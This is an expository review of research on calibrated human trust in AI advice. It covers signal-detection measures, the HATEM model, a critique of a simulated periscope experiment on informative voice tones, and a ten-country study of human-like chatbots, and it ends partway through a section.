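# What makes users trust AI systems as much as they should: explanations, stated limits and human-like presentation

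## Calibrated trust and how experiments measure it

Calibrated trust is trust that matches a system's actual reliability. A person with calibrated trust in an AI system accepts its advice when the advice is right and rejects it when the advice is wrong. The idea comes from engineering psychology, where researchers studied how pilots, ships' crews and plant operators work with automatic equipment. It now applies to chatbots, diagnostic aids and any other system that offers an answer and leaves a person to decide what to do with it. Designers can change how much people trust such a system by, for example, giving it a face and a name, having it admit doubt, or adding explanations to its answers. Whether these changes also help people notice wrong answers is a separate question.

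People can trust automation too much or too little. In *Trust in Automation*, a review that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, Lee and See (2004) describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also mention paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so missed the benefits the controllers could have brought.

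### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's advice, whatever one thinks of the system. Intentions and circumstances affect whether trust leads to reliance. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. An operator may also have to rely on a system they distrust. Overreliance means accepting advice that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting advice that is right.

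Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust and what the automation can do. They draw it as a graph with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical axis, so trust matches capability along the diagonal. People above the diagonal trust the system too much and use it where it fails, while people below it trust the system too little and leave it unused even when it is capable. A design that raises trust is therefore an improvement only for people who started below the diagonal.

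Matching capability on average is a weak requirement, and Lee and See add two more, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when capability varies widely but trust hardly changes. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. Someone who trusts a chatbot to translate a letter but distrusts its arithmetic shows functional specificity. Trust that follows the system's capability from moment to moment shows temporal specificity. For advice, temporal specificity matters most, because a system with a steady accuracy of 70 per cent can still be right about one question and wrong about the next.

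People who are inclined to trust automation do not necessarily miss more of its errors. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while low scorers detected only 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

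### The advice experiment

Most of the evidence on AI advice comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers choose a task with known answers, such as classifying skin lesions or spotting fake hotel reviews. A person sees each case with the AI's advice, which is sometimes wrong, and then gives a final answer. Psychologists call this a judge-advisor system, with the person as the judge. To test a feature such as an explanation, researchers show one group the advice with the feature and another the same advice without it.

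In one-step experiments, people see the AI's advice from the start. In two-step experiments, they first answer alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases. Twenty used the two-step design and four used the one-step design, so some used both. Twenty tested novices and seven used simulated AI, so applying the results to doctors or engineers calls for caution.

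Experiments use the two-step version because agreement is a poor measure of reliance. Suppose a person working alone answers 60 per cent of two-option questions correctly, and an independent system answers 70 per cent correctly. Both will be right in 42 per cent of cases and both wrong in 12 per cent, so they will agree 54 per cent of the time even if the person never sees the system's advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore reports the agreement fraction alongside a switch fraction, which is how often people adopt the advice when their first answer differed from it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. Under this definition, reliance is undefined when the two agree.

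*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out four possible outcomes when a person's initial answer differs from the AI's advice and one of them is right. If the person was right, they can keep their answer or overrely on the AI by switching to its wrong advice. If the person was wrong, they can switch to the AI's correct advice or underrely on it by keeping their answer. Numerical estimates allow a finer measure, the "weight of advice", which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as the degree to which people shift towards the advice. For example, someone who guesses 100, reads advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway towards the advice.

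These measures depend on people giving a first answer before they see the AI's advice, which they often don't do in ordinary use. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study of students' conversations with ChatGPT, points out that students may consult the system as their primary source, and then they have no earlier answer to switch from. Asking for a first answer probably also changes behaviour, because it makes people think before they see the advice and perhaps makes them want to defend their answer.

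### Telling right advice from wrong

Signal detection theory offers a way to measure whether people can tell right advice from wrong. It separates the ability to distinguish two kinds of event from a general readiness to say yes. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to advice. Let $H$, the hit rate, be the share of right advice that a person accepts, and $F$, the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice that the person accepts. The measure of discrimination is then d′ (d-prime):

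$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $z$ converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 90 per cent about 1.28 and 20 per cent about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the person accepts wrong advice as readily as right advice. Since $z$ has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent, researchers move these rates slightly towards 50 per cent. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses d′ to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, and makes this adjustment by adding 0.5 to the number of hits or false alarms and 1 to the number of cases.

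Three hypothetical users each receive 100 pieces of advice, 70 right and 30 wrong. A user who rejects a piece of advice uses their own answer, which is right 60 per cent of the time.

| User | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | d′ | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 63 | 27 | 0 | 69 |
| B | 63 | 6 | about 2.1 | about 82 |
| C | 49 | 21 | 0 | 67 |

User A accepts 90 per cent of all advice. User B accepts 90 per cent of the right advice and 20 per cent of the wrong, which gives a d′ of 1.28 + 0.84, or about 2.1. B's total is the 63 right pieces accepted plus 60 per cent of the 31 pieces rejected. User C has heard that the system is right 70 per cent of the time and accepts 70 per cent of its advice at random. On average, C's trust matches the system's reliability exactly, but C gets fewer answers right than A, and fewer than the 70 that come from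 accepting everything unread.

For users with a d′ of 0, the total depends only on how much advice they accept, rising linearly from 60 if they reject everything to 70 if they accept everything. More trust helps these users only because the system is more accurate than they are. If they were right 80 per cent of the time on their own, more trust would lower the total. Only users who can tell right advice from wrong can get past 70, up to a maximum of 88 for someone who accepts all the right advice and rejects all the wrong advice.

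Berger and colleagues give a general formula for tasks with two options. With $p_H$ for the person's accuracy alone and $p_{AI}$ for the system's, the share of correct final answers is

$$p_H\,p_{AI} + p_H(1-p_{AI})(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_{AI}\,H$$

The first term covers cases where both the person and the system are right. In the second, the person is right and rejects wrong advice, and in the third, the person is wrong and accepts right advice. The formula assumes that the person and the system err independently and that people keep their answer when the system agrees with it, so $H$ and $F$ now refer only to cases of disagreement. With accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, it gives the same 69, 82 and 67.

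The criterion, $c = -\tfrac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, measures how readily a person accepts. Negative values mean that the person accepts readily. A and C differ only in their criterion, which is about −1.28 for A and about −0.52 for C.

Real users resemble B less than one would hope. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with 41,809 decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. People's own judgement conflicted with the AI's in about a third of cases. In these conflicts, people adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those pooled rates correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4. People also accepted too little advice, given that the AI was right in 77 per cent of all cases. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone 51 per cent, so simply taking more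 advice would have helped a good deal.

When researchers only count errors, they can draw contradictory conclusions about user A. A seems to rely on the advice too little, because A's 69 correct answers are fewer than blind acceptance would bring. But A also seems to rely on it too much, having accepted 27 wrong pieces of advice and rejected only 7 right ones. Guo and colleagues point to this contradiction in earlier experiments and resolve it by splitting the loss in two. They compare a person's score with the scores of two rational decision-makers, one with the same information and one held to the person's overall level of reliance. The difference between the two rational scores is the reliance loss, which comes from accepting too much or too little advice overall. The rest of the loss is the discrimination loss, which comes from accepting the wrong pieces. C accepts the right number of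 pieces but selects them badly, and so has only a discrimination loss, provided that the information needed to choose better was available.

A change in criterion can also go unnoticed when accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present. (The d′ here describes skill at the word task itself, not skill at accepting advice.)

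A person's d′ can also reflect what they already know. A dermatologist, for example, may reject wrong advice because she knows skin lesions, without help from any feature the designers added. A feature's contribution is therefore the difference in d′ between people who had it and people who did not.

### What people say and what they do

Questionnaires are easier to run than these experiments. The most widely used is the Trust in Automation Scale (Jian and colleagues, 2000), which asks people to rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, such as "I am confident in the system" and, scored in reverse, "The system is deceptive". In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the scale and derived a three-item version that researchers can use in the middle of a task. In their first study, 270 people read a short account of a self-driving car, an assistant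 for choosing phone plans or a diagnostic app that had performed well or badly. Scores were 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher for the systems that had performed well, and they predicted whether people said they would follow the system.

That is a respectable result for a questionnaire, but nobody in the study accepted or rejected any advice, so it shows only that one set of self-reports predicted another. The scale also mixes trust with other concepts. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, note that the item "I am familiar with the system" seems to measure neither trust nor trustworthiness, because one could trust a completely unfamiliar system.

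Self-reported trust does not always match behavioural trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews many cases in which people say they trust a system but then do not use it, possibly because the risk feels too high. Evidence for the opposite pattern is newer and more limited. In one cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about equally after advice from either.

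Behaviour also reflects things other than trust. A person short of time may accept advice they doubt. Some researchers use the trust game, in which a player hands money to a partner who decides how much to return, and put an AI in the partner's place. Everett and colleagues observe that an AI is unlikely to value money as people do, so it is less clear what the amount handed over shows about the player's trust. Even an accurate measure of behavioural trust does not show discrimination, the ability to tell the AI's correct answers from its errors. User C could report a trust of 70 per cent, act on it exactly, and still catch errors only by luck.

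### Cues, and four ways for them to fail

The Trustworthiness Assessment Model of Schlicker and colleagues, adapted from psychological theories of how people judge one another's character, helps explain what would have to change for C to become B. People can't observe a system's actual trustworthiness directly, so they form a perceived trustworthiness from cues such as a published accuracy figure, an error, an explanation or a company's logo. The two match only if four conditions hold: the cue is relevant, meaning that it varies with actual trustworthiness; it is available to the user; the user detects it; and the user interprets it correctly and gives it the right weight.

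Each condition can fail separately. The quality of the training data is relevant, but users often can't get information about it. If the maker publishes that information behind an inconspicuous link, it is available, but most people will miss it. People also weight information wrongly in known ways. Laypeople tend to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests, and errors that a system makes early in its use count for more than later ones.

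On this account, human likeness may not be a relevant cue. A designer can make any system look human, so the appearance need not reflect what the system can do, yet people often use it to judge capability. The Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) of Carter, Loft and Visser allows an exception. It predicts that human likeness helps when it carries information about coming errors.

A cue is diagnostic if it differs between right and wrong answers, so a cue can be relevant without being diagnostic. An accuracy figure of 95 per cent is relevant to the system as a whole, but it is the same for every answer, so users cannot use it to identify the 5 per cent that are wrong. The figure can shift the criterion (how readily users accept answers) but cannot by itself raise d′ (how well they distinguish right answers from wrong ones).

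Schlicker and colleagues also define a system's actual trustworthiness relative to the user's standards. A novice who wants better results than they could get alone may rightly accept a system that is 85 per cent accurate, while an expert may need 95 per cent. The researchers distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones. If a normally capable system fails and no available cue pointed to the failure, a user who trusted it was wrong but judged reasonably, and the designer is the one who needs to fix the problem.

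Schlicker and colleagues object that researchers define and measure "trust calibration" inconsistently. Some mean a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness. Others mean a match between trust and a property of the system, usually its accuracy, though it is unclear how a degree of trust could match a percentage. Still others mean correct behaviour, accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones, which Schlicker and colleagues would rather call calibrated trusting behaviour. The definition matters because user C has calibrated trust if the term means a match with accuracy, but not if it means correct behaviour. Their objection to the vocabulary seems right, but "calibrated trust" here still means correct behaviour, because that determines whether advice does any good.

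### Features that might supply better cues

Design changes meant to improve reliance have had mixed results. In their review, Raees and Papangelis count seven studies in which the intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it worsened it and six with no explicit effect. The features designers try change different parts of the path from cue to decision.

Human-like presentation means giving a system a face, name, voice, personality or social manner. It may or may not lead to anthropomorphism, in which users attribute human characteristics to the system. A face or a friendly tone usually stays the same from one answer to the next, so it can make people accept more or fewer of the system's answers. It can improve their discrimination between right and wrong answers only if something about it changes when the system is likely to be wrong.

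Stated limits are statements from a system or its maker about where the system fails. A description of weaknesses given before use helps if users later recognise the kind of question it covers. A hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", is attached to a particular answer, so users don't have to recognise the risky question themselves. The hedge is informative to the extent that the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, and users must still notice it and give it the right weight.

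Users can check explanations and sources. A false step in the reasoning, or a source that does not support the claim, is a diagnostic cue that the answer may be wrong. But checking takes effort and often knowledge, and a system can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

With feedback, users find out whether the advice was right, but only after they have judged it. That is too late to help with that answer, but over repeated use they can learn which cues deserve weight. Schlicker and colleagues leave open whether people who use a system repeatedly get better at reading it or grow used to it and stop paying attention.

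## The Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model and its periscope experiment

The Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM) offers a reason why a human-like feature might help people catch an automated aid's errors in one system but not in another. Owen Carter developed the model in a doctoral thesis at the University of Western Australia, *‘I’ve got your back, Jack’*. Carter, Loft and Visser then tested its predictions in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* (2023), where students identified ships through a simulated submarine periscope.

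### A model built on prediction

The model describes a loop that a user goes through each time the system does something. The user predicts how the system will perform, based on what they can see of the present situation and some understanding of how reliable the system is and what makes it fail. Then they see how it performed. If it did what they expected, they become more confident in their next prediction. If it surprised them, they lose confidence and revise their understanding. For example, a driver whose satellite navigation loses its position in tunnels is surprised the first time it happens. By the tenth tunnel, the driver expects the failure, ignores the arrow until the tunnel ends, and relies on the device everywhere else as before.

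The loop is based on a view from cognitive science that the brain is essentially a machine for making predictions. Carter and colleagues therefore define trust as a person's confidence in their ability to predict the automation's errors. Lee and See define it quite differently, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals.

Reviews of trust in automation list many influences on it, including the user's age and expertise, the workload, the risk, and the system's reliability and transparency. HATEM accepts all of these but claims that each affects trust only by helping people predict errors more accurately. On this account, even a reliability figure matters only for what it implies about the probability of failure. Because the figure doesn't show when failures will occur, trust based on it alone should be fragile, and an unexpected error should damage trust more than one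 the user predicted.

Under the model, human likeness will improve trust calibration only if it helps the system communicate something useful about the present situation and that information helps people predict failures. A face by itself does neither. It may raise expectations at first, since people apply habits from dealing with one another to machines, but the effect should fade as experience corrects those expectations. Carter and colleagues cite an experiment in which novices reported more trust in robots that moved their heads like people, until they better understood what the robots could do.

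HATEM predicts that the information need not come in human form, so a warning lamp would also work if it signalled how likely an error was. Human form might still help, because people already know how to read it. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013) gave a semi-automated car a cartoon character that shrugged when the system was uncertain. Drivers who saw the character reported more trust, calibrated it better and responded faster than drivers who did not. Carter and colleagues attribute these benefits to the information in the shrug rather than the character's human look, but the study cannot separate the two because it compared a shrugging character with no character.

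### The periscope task

To separate them, an experiment needs two nearly identical human-like features, only one of which carries information. Carter and colleagues used tone of voice to create this contrast.

Ninety-eight undergraduates took part online. The researchers excluded three who failed attention checks and two who took more than two hours, which left 93. Each student saw 96 pictures of ships and had to name each ship's class (warship or merchant vessel) and heading (one of eight). The pictures covered every combination of class, heading, range (near or far) and visibility (clear, haze or fog). For each picture, an aid called SAM, short for Ship Automated Modelling, gave a class and a heading. The student could accept the advice, or reject it and enter both items by hand, and received immediate feedback either way. SAM was right about 48 ships. For the other 48, it got either the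 class or the heading wrong, never both.

Some students saw SAM as the face of a humanoid robot, which the researchers call the avatar. Others saw a camera eye modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The researchers picked the avatar from ten candidates by showing 50 online workers every pair and asking which robot looked more competent and trustworthy.

Students with either picture heard one of three voices, all of them the same man's, with a robotic resonance:

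- The monotone voice gave class and heading without inflection.
- The random voice gave one of the two items with the rising tone of a question and the other with the falling tone of a statement, in no relation to SAM's errors.
- The informative voice used a falling tone for both items when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, it used a rising tone for the wrong item and a falling tone for the other.

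(Two passages in the paper have "upward" and "downward" the wrong way round, but the rest of the text makes the design clear.)

All students received ten minutes of training and a written warning that SAM worked well in clear conditions, had trouble in haze and had far more trouble in fog, especially with distant ships. They also read that people are still far better than computers at recognising images in poor visibility. Only the students with the informative voice learned that SAM's tone expressed certainty or doubt, and they had to tell the two tones apart before they could start.

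### What the voices changed

Carter and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. A factor of 1 favours neither hypothesis. They follow a convention in which a factor below 3 is hardly worth mentioning and one above 100 is decisive.

| Voice | Rated human likeness | d′ | Questionnaire trust | Confidence in accepted advice (1–7) |
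|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone | 0.93 | 2.06 | 4.55 | 4.99 |
| Random | 1.65 | 2.16 | 4.90 | 4.97 |
| Informative | 2.02 | 4.54 | 5.39 | 5.79 |

The human likeness ratings come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which has scales such as machinelike to humanlike. The trust scores come from the nine-item Trust of Autonomous Systems Test (TOAST), which students filled in at the end. A person with a d′ of 2.06 and no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice accepts about 85 per cent of the right advice and 15 per cent of the wrong. At a d′ of 4.54, that person accepts about 99 per cent of the right advice and 1 per cent of the wrong.

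Random inflection made SAM seem more human than the monotone voice did (Bayes factor 57), but the evidence favoured no difference in d′ (Bayes factor 4.7). The informative voice used the same two tones as the random one, and their human likeness ratings did not clearly differ. However, d′ was more than twice as high with the informative voice, and the evidence for that difference is overwhelming. The students benefited from the link between tone and error, not from the tones themselves.

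Appearance made no detectable difference. Students had a d′ of 2.87 with the camera eye and 3.06 with the avatar, and the Bayes factor was 3.7 in favour of no difference. Both groups averaged 4.93 on the trust questionnaire.

HATEM also predicts that people improve with experience if they have useful information but not otherwise. From the first 16 ships to the last 16, d′ rose from 3.16 to 3.85 with the informative voice, with a Bayes factor of 16.7 in favour of an improvement. With the random voice, d′ went from 1.59 to 1.70, with a Bayes factor of 3.4 in favour of no improvement. With the monotone voice, it went from 1.63 to 2.13, but the Bayes factor of 1.1 was inconclusive. Confidence in accepted advice rose from 5.59 to 6.02 with the informative voice and stayed at about 5.0 with the other two.

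### Errors that followed a rule

The reliabilities that Carter and colleagues report cast doubt on their explanation for the other two groups' low scores, which is that nothing in those conditions helped students predict SAM's errors.

SAM was right about all the ships in clear conditions, half of those in haze and none of those in fog. It was also right about 67 per cent of near ships and 33 per cent of far ones. Each combination of visibility and range had 16 pictures, so SAM was right about 32 of the 48 near ships and 16 of the 48 far ones. The 16 far ships it got right were the ones in clear conditions, so it must have been wrong about every far ship in haze. The 32 near ships it got right must have been the 16 in clear conditions and the 16 in haze.

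| Right advice, out of 16 | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 16 | 16 |
| Haze | 16 | 0 |
| Fog | 0 | 0 |

Visibility and range together therefore determined whether SAM's advice was right. In the paper's example, SAM "predictably" mistakes a warship at close range in fog for a merchant vessel. A student who accepted all the advice in clear conditions, accepted it only for near ships in haze and rejected the rest would have judged it correctly every time, without needing to make out the ship. All the students could see the visibility and the range, had read a warning that mentioned both, and received feedback 96 times.

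The wording of the warning may explain why they still fell short. It ranks the conditions from clear to haze to fog but gives no rule for haze, where range determined whether the advice was right. A student who accepted all advice in clear conditions, rejected all of it in fog and tossed a coin in haze would on average accept 40 of the 48 right pieces of advice and 8 of the 48 wrong ones, for a d′ of about 1.9. The two groups without the informative voice scored 2.06 and 2.16. Other habits could produce the same scores, since students could check the ships with their own eyes, and accepting bad advice in fog spared them from entering two answers by hand. But the scores are roughly what one would expect if students understood that visibility mattered and missed the role of range.

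If so, all the students had the same information, but the informative voice gave a finished verdict on each item, while the other students had to work one out from two features of the picture and a vague warning. In terms of Schlicker and colleagues' model, a relevant cue was available to everybody, and most students either failed to detect it or failed to use it properly. This may be the more useful finding for designers, since users of real systems also overlook available cues.

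The result fits HATEM less well. If people learn by comparing expectation with outcome, 96 rounds with feedback should have taught the monotone group a good part of the rule. Carter and colleagues predicted no change in that group, which follows from the model only if there was nothing to learn. The data also do not show that the groups learned at different rates. The monotone group gained 0.50 in d′, and the informative group gained 0.69. A direct test of whether the change over time depended on the voice favored no such difference by about nine to one. The researchers then tested each group separately because HATEM had predicted the pattern, but finding an improvement in one group and an unclear result in another does not show that the two differ.

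### A signal that was never wrong

The informative voice rose on all 48 wrong pieces of advice and on none of the 48 right ones, so a student only had to reject whatever came with a rising tone. No real system detects its own errors this reliably. With only two classes of ship, an aid that could tell that "merchant" was wrong could answer "warship" instead. I therefore read the d′ of 4.54 as an upper limit on what a signal of doubt can achieve.

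The informative group was also the only one that practised hearing the signal and knew what it meant. It therefore differed from the others in both signal and training, and the design cannot separate the two effects. The researchers could hardly have trained the random group, whose tones meant nothing. Carter and colleagues call tone of voice a "naturalistic" medium, but to support that, they would need a group that picked up the informative voice's meaning without any explanation.

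The random voice is not quite a neutral comparison either, because its listeners heard a questioning tone in every piece of advice, while listeners to the informative voice heard one in half of them. This could have made the random version of SAM sound always unsure, but it seems to have done no harm, as d′ was the same as with the monotone voice.

The experiment supports the claim that information about errors helps. It doesn't show whether a human-like voice conveys that information better than text, a number or a coloured light, because no group received it in those forms. According to HATEM, a coloured light should work.

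Carter and colleagues also conclude that predictability matters more than reliability for calibrated trust, because the informative group did so well with an aid that was right only half the time. Researchers have traditionally assumed that an aid needs to be right about 70 per cent of the time before people will trust it. But the experiment can't show which influence matters more, because SAM was right half the time for every group, and comparing the two would require varying both. The paper also does not report how many ships each group identified correctly, which is what a submarine's crew would care about, since a student who rejects bad advice in fog may still misidentify the ship.

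### A signal that is sometimes wrong

No direct replication of the periscope experiment appears to exist. The closest later test comes from the same university, shares an author with the original, and uses a more realistic signal. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. For 67 of the students, each recommendation was labelled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that the aid was right 90 per cent of the time when highly confident and 60 per cent when somewhat confident. These figures were accurate, as in every 100 missions the aid was right in 45 of its 50 highly confident recommendations and 30 of its 50 somewhat confident ones.

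The labels made no difference to discrimination (d′ was 1.98 with them and 1.99 without), although students did pay attention to them. When the label was "highly confident", students accepted 91 per cent of the right advice and rejected 64 per cent of the wrong advice. When it was "somewhat confident", they accepted 87 per cent of the right advice and rejected 74 per cent of the wrong advice. The labels therefore shifted the students' criterion from one mission to the next, and their losses on confident errors offset their gains on doubtful advice.

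This result is only weak evidence against HATEM, which predicts that any signal of error probability will improve calibration, because the label added little to what students could learn by checking the display. Somewhat confident advice was still right more often than not, so the label alone never justified rejecting it. Under the standard assumptions of signal detection theory, even a student who weighed the label and the display ideally would have raised d′ by only about 0.2, and with about 65 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of that size. The experiment does show how much of the periscope result depended on a perfect signal.

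In the same experiment, d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15 when the display also showed how the aid had calculated its scores, so that students could look for a faulty step. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* used the same kind of mission task and tested general reminders to take their time and check the display when their trust was inappropriate. The reminders did not make people's use of the advice more accurate.

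### Appearance, questionnaires and an odd set of averages

Appearance made no difference to trust in the experiment, but students may not have seen the avatar as more human than the camera eye. In the main sample, they rated the camera eye at 1.56 for human likeness and the avatar at 1.46, with a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of no difference. The experiment therefore may not have tested whether perceived human likeness affects trust.

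Carter and colleagues suspected that the students had nothing to compare their picture with, since each saw only one, so they asked 17 other people to rate both. This group found the avatar far more human. The explanation is plausible, and other studies that showed each person a single version have had the same difficulty. But the 17 raters were 43 years old on average, compared with 21 for the students, and the raters judged the pictures without working with SAM. The paper's abstract calls the avatar the more human-like of the two without mentioning that this comes from the follow-up. It is safe to conclude only that replacing a lens with this particular robot face, for an aid that already had a man's name and voice, changed nothing the researchers could detect.

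The voices are better evidence about human likeness because the students did hear a difference, but the range of human likeness was small. The ratings seem to run from 0 to 4, which would put the most human-sounding voice at about the midpoint. The experiment also could not detect the early boost in trust that HATEM predicts from superficial human likeness, because students filled in the trust questionnaire only after 96 rounds of feedback, when the boost should have disappeared.

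The scores on that questionnaire give little evidence of a difference between the informative and random voices, which averaged 5.39 and 4.90 (Bayes factor 1.24). Only the gap between the informative and monotone voices has good support (Bayes factor 56). The abstract nevertheless claims decisive evidence that the informative voice did better than both others on every trust measure, including self-reported trust. The informative voice was ahead of the random one by about half a standard deviation on the questionnaire and about 1.75 standard deviations on d′. Part of the questionnaire gap may not concern trust, since TOAST also measures how well people feel they understand the system, and one group had received an explanation of SAM's signals.

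The questionnaire was also a poor guide to who could spot errors. Among students with the random voice, self-reported trust and d′ had a correlation of zero, and among those with the monotone voice the correlation was weak and uncertain. Only with the informative voice did students who discriminated better report clearly more trust, with a correlation of 0.57. (The paper prints the same correlation and the same Bayes factor for d′ and confidence in that group, so one of the two pairs is probably a copying error.)

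Confidence ratings are hard to compare between groups because students gave them only for advice they accepted. Students who heard the informative voice accepted almost only correct advice, which came with clear pictures and nearby ships. The other groups' averages include more ships in fog and distant haze, so some of the difference in confidence may reflect which pictures were averaged.

The d′ figures are also hard to reconcile. With the informative voice, d′ was 3.16 in the first block and 3.85 in the last, but 4.54 overall. If the overall figure is the average of the six blocks, the middle four must have averaged about 5.1, well above the last. It may instead have been calculated from all 96 ships together. That could give a higher figure, because acceptance rates of 0 and 100 per cent are usually adjusted before calculating d′, and the adjustment lowers d′ more when there are fewer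 cases. Under a common rule that moves such rates by half a case, a perfect score gives a d′ of about 3.1 in a block with eight right and eight wrong pieces of advice, and about 4.6 over all 96 ships. But the last block could not have averaged 3.85 under that rule, so Carter and colleagues must have used a different adjustment, which they do not describe. The informative group was far ahead in the blocks as well, so the order of the groups is not in doubt, but the exact size of its lead and any comparison with d′ in other experiments are uncertain.

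### Trust in a system that is always wrong

SAM was always wrong in fog. A student who had noticed this could predict its performance perfectly and would reject all its advice. Under HATEM's definition, that student trusts SAM completely in fog, because nothing it does there surprises them. Under Lee and See's definition, which is closer to ordinary usage, the student does not trust SAM in fog at all, because they expect no help from it.

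Carter and colleagues give two definitions of trust. In one, trust is a person's confidence in their own predictions. In the other, which accompanies the diagram of the model, trust is how closely the reliability a person experiences matches the reliability they expect. Most researchers would call the second calibration. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, for example, defines calibration by how far believed and actual trustworthiness differ. If trust is this match, nobody can trust a system too much. The crew of the Royal Majesty expected accurate navigation and did not get it, so on this definition they trusted their equipment very little, although they followed it until the ship ran aground. The first definition fits the crew better, since people can be confident and mistaken, but it still implies that the student trusts SAM in fog.

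A defender of HATEM could reply that advice is useful because it is predictable. This holds for the class of a ship, where there are only two options, so an aid that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right once its user knows. For the heading, knowing that the advice is wrong rules out only one of eight options, so an aid that is always right would be more useful.

The difficulty does not affect d′, on which the student in fog gets full credit for rejecting bad advice. HATEM makes most sense as a theory of how people tell good advice from bad, and the contrast between the random and informative voices supports it as one. The broader claim, that everything else affects trust only by improving the prediction of errors, is harder to defend. It is true by definition if trust means accurate prediction, but if trust means what people report, or how readily they accept advice, a single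 feature that raises trust without improving prediction would refute it.

Human likeness may be such a feature, but the evidence conflicts. *How Does the Anthropomorphism of Automated Vehicles Shape Human Trust?* pooled 66 articles and found no significant overall effect, while *Talking body* cites a meta-analysis of 78 studies of robots that found a medium-sized positive effect on perceived trust. HATEM is consistent with a boost in trust that fades as people get to know a system, but not with one that lasts while people remain just as bad at foreseeing errors.

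## Human-like chatbots in ten countries, and studies in which human likeness raised trust

The students in the periscope experiment rated the robot face as no more human than the camera eye, so Carter and colleagues learned little about how trust changes when people find a system more human. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) reported a larger project in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, in which 3,500 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. When the researchers gave the chatbot a more human manner, people rated it as more human and wrote to it more, but they did not entrust it with more money. Earlier experiments, with a talking car and with advisers that gradually fail, had suggested that human likeness raises trust.

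### What makes a chatbot seem human

In Study 1, the researchers examined what people notice when they judge how human a chatbot is. They recruited 200 people in the United States and 100 in each of nine other countries: Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria and South Korea. Participants chatted with the chatbot for about four minutes about everyday subjects such as food. They all knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot never to claim to be human or to have a body or emotions. Even so, 68 per cent rated it somewhat or completely humanlike, 78 per cent empathetic and 75 per cent conscious.

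In answers to open questions about what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent of people mentioned consciousness, morality or a soul. Far more wrote about the flow of the conversation (32.1 per cent), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4 per cent), how fast it replied (22.5 per cent) and whether it seemed authentic (18.4 per cent). Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suspect that including an item about consciousness in a questionnaire prompts some people to agree with it.

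The percentages are approximate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, sorted the answers into 38 categories, and it matched the labels of two human coders only moderately well. The coders also disagreed with each other a good deal, with a mean Cohen's kappa of 0.28 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The gap between answers given by a third of people and those given by almost nobody is reliable, but the order of the four most common answers may not be.

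Ratings for human likeness also differed by country, averaging 3.98 out of 5 in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Ratings tended to rise with a country's cultural distance from the United States, but the correlation of 0.52 is not statistically significant with ten countries. People in different countries also use rating scales differently, which could explain part of the gap.

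### More messages, but no more money

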